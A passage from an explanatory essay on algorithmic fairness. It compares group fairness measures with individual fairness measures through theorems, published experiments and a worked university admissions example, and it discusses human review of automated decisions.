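But Eidelson points out that the principle assumes, without explaining why, that the man had a right not to lose out because of his sex. The employer may also deny that it acted for the sake of a group. If it adjusted women's scores because it thought each had overcome more than her file showed, it would say that the women it invited had stronger claims than he did. The dispute is then again about what caused the gap in scores and whether an average correction is accurate for each woman who benefits.

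### Does human review work?

Binns mentions the common remedy of having a person review the algorithm's output. The reviewer can consider facts that the model ignores and any mitigating circumstances. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. The encyclopedia gives two more reasons to involve a person. Linda Eggert argues that machines cannot appreciate the moral side of what they do, and Danielle Citron points out that some decisions require a process in which people can challenge the result and be heard.

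Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation partly reflects this view by giving people a right not to have software alone make decisions that significantly affect them. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* warns that the provision reveals a misconception about how people and automated systems work together. A reviewer who approves whatever the model recommends would not help Ruth.

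Reviewers who do use their discretion can widen a gap between groups. The encyclopedia reports a study by Albright of judges who were free to depart from bail recommendations based on risk scores. The judges were more likely to impose cash bail against the recommendation when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white. Individual justice requires this kind of discretion, and the finding does not rule out that the judges sometimes caught real exceptions.

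When good reasons are rare, even an unbiased reviewer can reduce the number of graduates by reading explanations. Suppose all 40 applicants with 1450 send one in. The reviewer recognises three of the four who have a reason like Ruth's, but also believes one in ten of the other 36, or about four people. About 67% of the seven she admits would graduate, compared with 70% of the seven applicants with 1500 whose places they take. Ruth probably gets her place, but the university ends up with slightly fewer graduates than if nobody had read the explanations. Asking for evidence, such as a letter from her father's doctor, would improve the result, though some applicants with good reasons would have no such letter.

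A university can check its reviewers with a group measure, by comparing how often they make exceptions for applicants from A and B who have the same score:

P(exception | A, score s) = P(exception | B, score s).

A difference would not prove bias, because more people in one group may have had a father to nurse. The university would have to reread the explanations to find out.

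## Whether the two families still conflict: theorems and measurements

If we compare how often reviewers make exceptions for applicants from A and B with the same score, we are using a group statistic to look for unequal treatment of similar people. The two families of measure can therefore work together, though much of the technical literature still treats them as rivals. Benítez-Peña and colleagues trace the incompatibilities to deeper tensions over values and call them "not merely technical artifacts". Binns thinks the incompatibilities are largely artefacts of applying the measures without first deciding what caused the gap between the groups. Several theorems are relevant to this dispute, and most depend on how one measures the distance between two people.

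### When similar treatment guarantees equal rates

Under the Lipschitz condition, as Dwork and colleagues proved, the gap between two groups' selection rates cannot exceed W, the earthmover distance between the groups:

|P(admitted | A) − P(admitted | B)| ≤ W(A, B).

When no two people are more than 1 apart, some permitted rule reaches this limit, so the condition guarantees nearly equal selection rates if and only if the groups are close under the metric.

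The admissions example shows why. We can pair each applicant from A with one from B who scored 100 points more, so that the ten with 1500 go with the ten with 1600, and so on. On the raw metric the partners in every pair are 1/3 apart, so their chances of a place may differ by at most 1/3. The gap in selection rates is the average of these differences, so it has the same limit. A lottery that gives each person a chance of (score − 1300)/300 reaches this limit, because it selects 60% of B and 26.7% of A, but it needs about 87 places. With only 60, the widest gap that the condition permits is about 29 percentage points, with about 44 places for B and 16 for A.

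(The requirement that distances not exceed 1 matters. If the university divided score gaps by 100 instead of 300, the earthmover distance would be 1 and the inequality would rule nothing out, although the widest gap the condition really permits would be 45 points.)

The 100-point adjustment puts the partners in each pair at distance zero, which is why it forces parity.

The theorem is about when the Lipschitz condition guarantees parity. A rule can satisfy both without any adjustment, for example by giving all 200 applicants a 30% chance of admission. But on the raw metric, this is the only rule satisfying both that never favors a lower-scoring applicant over a higher-scoring one. Only about 34 of the 60 people it admits would graduate, compared with 46 under the 1500 cutoff.

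Dwork and colleagues also describe what can go wrong when a metric places two groups far apart. In their example, a lender advertises to a population in which 10% of people belong to a protected group. The metric, based on something like credit scores, splits everyone into a low cluster and a distant high cluster. The low cluster contains 90% of the protected group, who make up half of it. The Lipschitz condition allows the lender to show the low cluster a worse offer, which may seem reasonable. It also allows a prejudiced lender to show the low cluster something hostile enough to drive them away, which would lose 90% of the protected group and only 10% of everyone else. Parity would prevent this, but only by forcing the lender to show nearly everyone the same mix of offers, whatever their credit.

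Their compromise, "fair affirmative action", keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group and relaxes it between groups. It matches each member of the protected group, with some randomness, to members of the other group and gives that person the treatment the matches would get. The result satisfies parity. People in different groups may get treatment that differs by more than the metric allows, but on average the excess is no greater than the distance between matched people. That excess is still unfair to someone who accepts the raw metric, but a correction to someone who thinks the metric undervalues the protected group.

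### Xu and Strohmer's incompatibility theorem

An equal lottery does not help a university select students who are likely to graduate, so Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, consider only rules that achieve parity with the smallest loss of accuracy. They look for the smallest revision to a model's predictions, measured by squared error, that gives every group the same distribution of predictions. The solution gives people with the same rank within their own groups the same prediction. For two groups of equal size, this is the midpoint of their original predictions.

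In the admissions example, the top ten in B have a forecast of 0.9 and the top ten in A a forecast of 0.7, so the revision gives all twenty 0.8. Everyone in A gains 0.1 and everyone in B loses 0.1. Ranking applicants by the revised forecasts leads to the 30–30 split. But an applicant from A with a score of 1500 now has 0.8, and an applicant from B with the same score has 0.6. Their original forecasts were both 0.7, so the Lipschitz condition requires

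|0.8 − 0.6| ≤ K × |0.7 − 0.7| = 0,

which is false however large the constant K is.

The theorem generalises this to predictions that vary continuously, assuming that the original predictions don't already satisfy parity and that the revised rule covers every possible prediction in every group, including combinations that nobody in the data has. Without the second assumption, if two groups' predictions never overlapped, no one in one group would share a prediction with anyone in the other, so the rule couldn't treat such a pair differently. Under both assumptions, the best parity rule violates the Lipschitz condition for every K, and so does every optimal compromise between parity and accuracy. If the university makes only half of the revision, two applicants with the same original forecast still end up 0.1 apart. Adding random noise with an average of zero doesn't help either, because people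 with the same original prediction are still treated differently on average.

Xu and Strohmer get a milder result from a looser condition, under which people whose predictions are less than ε apart must get revised predictions less than δ apart. This lets equals differ a little. Let L be the largest change that the revision makes to anyone's prediction. Parity at the lowest cost then satisfies the condition whenever

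L ≤ (δ − ε)/2.

In the admissions example, L is 0.1, so δ must exceed ε by at least 0.2. A university that tolerates only half that difference can make half the revision, and ranking applicants by the half-revised forecasts produces the 40–20 split.

All of this defines the distance between two people as the difference between their original predictions, whatever their groups. That is a raw metric. Suppose the university believes that unjust circumstances account for the whole gap and measures distance after adding 0.2 to every forecast in A, the equivalent of 100 points. The applicant from A with 1500 is then at distance 0.2 from the applicant from B with 1500, and at distance zero from someone in B with 1600. The revised forecasts are 0.8 for A's 1500, 0.8 for B's 1600 and 0.6 for B's 1500, so they differ by exactly as much as the people do. The revision that violated the Lipschitz condition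 for every K now satisfies it with K = 1. (If the two groups' predictions had different shapes, the revision could also stretch distances within a group, and a fixed bonus would not be enough.)

Xu and Strohmer almost make this point. They remark that parity at the lowest cost also treats similar people similarly, if one judges similarity by people's positions within their own group, as Roemer does. They call this relative similarity and contrast it with absolute similarity, which compares positions in the whole population. The theorem implies that no rule can fully respect both when the groups differ, but it isn't a reason to prefer either.

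Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite the theorem for the broader claim that group and individual fairness cannot hold together "except in trivial cases". The theorem doesn't support so broad a claim, because the looser condition can hold in cases that are far from trivial. Their definition of individual fairness also rules out a group-adjusted metric, because it compares people only by their non-sensitive features. They are right that a disagreement about values underlies the mathematics, but the disagreement is between people who would adjust the metric and people who would not, as Binns would expect. The survey's closing discussion includes his view that apparent conflicts may come from applying measures to data shaped by existing inequality.

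### Equalised odds without the jumps

Some of the conflict comes from the methods used to satisfy a group measure. To reach equalised odds, Hardt and colleagues' method may give a group two cutoffs. Everyone above the upper cutoff is accepted, everyone below the lower one is rejected, and everyone in between has the same fixed chance of acceptance. A common version for yes-or-no predictions flips some of those predictions, and *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) explains that the people whose predictions are flipped are chosen at random.

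*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) shows how badly this method can treat similar people. In the paper's lending example, a white borrower with a credit score of 25 has a 50% chance of a loan, while one with a score of 24.5 has no chance, although their risks of default are almost the same. A white borrower with a score of 49.5 also has a 50% chance, although the one with a score of 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. Some Black borrowers have a 97.2% chance, which the method offers to no white borrower.

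Their remedy replaces the flat step between the two cutoffs with a curve that rises with the score and has a limited slope. They choose the curve so that the group's error rates still satisfy equalised odds. The jumps disappear, and a borrower who improves their score also improves their chances. So the procedure caused the original violation within each group, and equalised odds did not require it.

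The problem remains between groups. Small and colleagues assume that two people with different protected characteristics are too different to count as similar, because the method applies different cutoffs to them. A white and a Black borrower with the same credit score may therefore have different chances of getting a loan. Under a raw metric that ignores race, this violates the Lipschitz condition, as do Xu and Strohmer's revised predictions. Treating all such pairs as dissimilar removes the violation by definition, but the lender's use of different cutoffs is not a good enough reason to do so.

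### Dividing unfairness into two parts

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, put both kinds of unfairness on one scale, using an index that economists developed for inequality of income. They define a person's benefit b as the decision minus the true outcome plus 1, where 1 is the favourable decision or outcome and 0 the unfavourable one. In admissions, someone who gets a place and drops out has a benefit of 2, someone who would have graduated but gets no place has 0, and everyone else has 1. For n people with an average benefit of m, one version of the index is

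I = (1/2n) × Σ [(bᵢ/m)² − 1].

It is zero when everyone has the same benefit. In an example with ten people, a classifier that makes four mistakes scores 0.2 and one that makes six scores 0.3.

The index is the exact sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. The between-group part is the index calculated as if each person received their group's average benefit. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group. The following figures are for the expected results in the admissions example and may not add up exactly because of rounding.

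| Places for B, A | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 10 | 0.009 | 0.294 | 0.304 |
| 40, 20 | 0 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| 30, 30 | 0.009 | 0.313 | 0.322 |

Moving ten places from B to A eliminates the between-group part but increases the within-group part by about twice as much, so the total rises. Speicher and colleagues warn that this can happen. In their experiments, existing methods removed unfairness between groups, but this could be a small fraction of the total, and removing it could leave the model less fair overall than one produced by ordinary training. Moving another ten places reopens the gap in the other direction, because the index compares places with outcomes and group A has fewer future graduates.

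However, "individual unfairness" in the index differs from inconsistency in the Lipschitz sense. When the numbers of places and future graduates are fixed, the index's total depends only on the number of wrong decisions, which is 80, 82 and 84 in the three rows. An equal lottery treats everyone identically, but it would produce about 105 wrong decisions and score much worse than any of the three. The table therefore shows a trade-off between equal average benefits and accuracy.

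The index also assumes that each person deserves their actual outcome. Suppose that racism on campus lowers every A student's chance of graduating by 20 percentage points, and that the university instead counts the outcomes they would have had without it. The between-group part of the index is then zero for the 30–30 split. The split also makes 92 wrong decisions, compared with 96 for the 1500 cutoff, so its total is lower too. The trade-off between the between-group part and the total therefore disappears under this different assumption about the cause of the gap.

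Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, suggest that whoever uses the algorithm may have to decide which part of the index matters more. They also say that whether group fairness may override individual fairness could depend on how far past bias has distorted the data. The distortion should be assessed first, because it can change which rule has the smaller between-group part.

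### Base rates in place of a similarity metric

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues that there is no principled way to choose a similarity metric for individuals. A second model trained to find the features that best predict the outcome would itself need to be checked for fairness, and checking it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric. Equally accurate models may also pick out different features, and so lead to different metrics. Human judges have biases too, as Fleisher objected.

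Groups, he thinks, are easier to compare, because two groups are similar with respect to an outcome to the extent that their base rates are similar. His measure, base rate tracking, requires the gap between the groups' average risk scores to equal the gap between their base rates:

average score in B − average score in A = p(B) − p(A).

Requiring the gap between groups' scores to be no larger than the gap between their base rates is a Lipschitz condition applied to groups instead of people. Requiring it to be no smaller adds the other half of Aristotle's maxim, that unlike cases should get unlike treatment. Eva intends this as an argument for group measures, but it also supports Binns because it derives a group measure from consistency, a principle people usually associate with individual measures.

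The forecasts in the admissions example satisfy base rate tracking, with averages of 0.66 and 0.46. Eva's measure applies to scores, though he says most of his argument carries over to yes-or-no decisions. Applied to places, it requires selection rates to differ by 20 percentage points, which rules out the 50–10 and 30–30 splits but allows the compromise of 40–20. The measure arrives at this compromise only by coincidence, without an estimate of how much of the gap is unjust, because base rates record how often each group graduates and contain no information about why.

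Base rate tracking therefore raises the same moral question as individual metrics. If racism on campus lowers A's graduation rate, the measure requires the scores to reflect the lower rate, just as the raw metric would. Eva mentions the argument that accurate predictions can be fair even then, and that an institution may still favour the disadvantaged group when it acts on them. Separating predictions from decisions in this way is coherent, but the university still faces the same decision about the 100 points.

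Averages can also hide unfairness within a group. Eva considers six kinds of discrimination that Dwork and colleagues wanted their condition to prevent. He finds that base rate tracking is about as good as their condition at detecting explicit discrimination and redlining, in which a lender uses people's neighbourhoods as a proxy for race. Base rate tracking does less well when an institution deliberately favours the weakest members of a group to give the group a bad record. If the university swaps the forecasts of a strong and a weak applicant from A, the average stays the same. Eva replies that other group measures, such as equal calibration or equal error rates, would detect such swaps in realistic cases, which involve many of them. One swapped pair would hardly affect any of these statistics, even though the strong applicant would have an obvious complaint.

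### What two applicants can prove

*What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) bases a formal distinction on the difference between a complaint about one pair and a complaint about an average. On their account, all fairness involves comparison. If a university rejects an applicant who later graduates with distinction elsewhere, that alone shows only that the university made a mistake. The applicant has a better claim of unfairness if a friend from the same school got in with lower grades.

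They call a measure individual if there is some fixed number k such that any violation can be proved by pointing to at most k people and how the rule treats them, whatever it does to everyone else. For the Lipschitz condition and the merit version, k is 2. The 1500 cutoff, for example, is certain to admit an applicant with 1500 and certain to reject one with 1450. Those two applicants are enough to show that it violates the Lipschitz condition on the raw metric, regardless of the other 198.

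No such number exists for statistical parity or equalised odds. The 1500 cutoff admits 10% of A and 50% of B. If the university had also rejected 400 further applicants from B, it would have admitted 10% of each group and satisfied parity, even though the decisions on the original 200 applicants would be the same. Enough additional applicants can always offset the disparity in a set of any fixed size.

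This difference remains even when measures from the two families rest on the same principle, as parity and the group-adjusted metric do for a university that attributes the whole gap to injustice. If the university breaks its commitment, a rejected applicant can prove a violation of the adjusted metric with only one other person's file, but proving a violation of parity requires the results for both groups. The families therefore differ in who can complain and what evidence they need, which matters when designing an appeals process.

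The proof is harder if the university uses a lottery. The Lipschitz condition applies to applicants' chances of admission, but a single draw shows only who won. Two applicants with the same score may get different results from a fair lottery, so for proof they would need to see the rule itself or the results of many draws.

Ben-David and colleagues also think that an individual measure should identify who has been mistreated. The Lipschitz condition can show that two people were treated too differently, but not which of them was mistreated. The merit version does identify that person, so it can be used to build a group measure by counting how many people in each group can prove mistreatment.

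| Rule | Mistreated, judging merit by raw scores | Mistreated, judging merit by adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50–10, one cutoff at 1500 | Nobody | 40 from A |
| 30–30 split | 40 from B | Nobody |

Under the 30–30 split, for example, the 40 applicants from B with 1500 or 1450 can all complain that someone from A got in with 1450. If merit means the adjusted score, they have no complaint, but 40 applicants from A have one against the single cutoff. The two columns are mirror images, so the university cannot choose a rule by counting complaints until it decides whether merit means the adjusted score.

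Counting complaints can also reward levelling down. If a university admits one of many similar applicants, all the others have a complaint, and the university can remove every complaint by rejecting the applicant it admitted. Ben-David and colleagues give this example and note that the rejection makes one person worse off and nobody better off.

### Experiments on real data

Researchers have tested many methods that combine the two families. Benítez-Peña and colleagues find that most of these methods were tested on the same few datasets, chiefly COMPAS, German credit records and the Adult benchmark. They cite a doctoral thesis by Wanying Zhou as evidence that improving group fairness can worsen individual fairness in practice. They also describe "accurate fairness", a proposal by Li, Wu and Su that requires individual treatment to match the true outcomes and suggests that some trade-offs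 result from biased data.

Xu and Strohmer give the most specific figures. They trained linear regressions and neural networks on two datasets. The first task was to predict the grades of 20,454 law students, grouped as white and non-white. The second was to predict the crime rates of 1,994 American communities, grouped by whether more than 30% of residents were African American. They then adjusted the predictions towards parity and estimated an upper limit for L, the largest change to any single prediction. An extra tolerance, δ − ε, of twice that limit guarantees compatibility with full parity.

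| Predictions | Model | Largest change, L | Extra tolerance needed, 2L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law students' grades | Linear regression | 0.959 | 1.92 |
| Law students' grades | Neural network | 1.265 | 2.53 |
| Communities' crime rates | Linear regression | 1.045 | 2.09 |
| Communities' crime rates | Neural network | 1.385 | 2.77 |

(For the neural network on the law students, a caption in the same paper gives L as 1.250.)

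With 30% of the extra tolerance, the first 30% of the path to parity is guaranteed to be compatible, and likewise for 60% and 90%. These percentages follow directly from the theorem; the experiment adds the size of L. L probably exaggerates the conflict for most people, because the guarantee has to cover the worst case. Moving the linear model for law students all the way to parity produced a loss of only 0.074 on Xu and Strohmer's measure, so the typical student's prediction must have changed far less than 0.959.

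Small and colleagues tested their curves on credit scores from 2003, with four racial groups, and on the COMPAS data, with four groups defined by race and sex. On both, they report better individual fairness with no loss of group fairness or accuracy. This is encouraging for anyone who must satisfy equalised odds, but the comparison covers only people within the same group, where the two families conflict least.

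None of these experiments used a group-adjusted metric. Xu and Strohmer measured the distance between predictions without regard to race, Small and colleagues compared scores within each group, and Speicher and colleagues used recorded outcomes in place of a metric. Kusner and colleagues came closest when they removed the part of law students' scores that race and sex explained, but they measured the loss of accuracy, not the conflict between the families. The published trade-offs therefore come from combining a group measure with unadjusted comparisons between people, and Binns does not deny that those can conflict.

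A more direct test of his claim would vary the adjustment on one dataset, from none to enough to close the gap. Since the full adjustment guarantees parity, the intermediate adjustments would be more informative. They would show how much conflict with parity remains for someone who attributes only part of the gap to injustice. In the admissions example, a 50-point adjustment halves the earthmover distance, so the selection rates could still differ by up to 17 percentage points.
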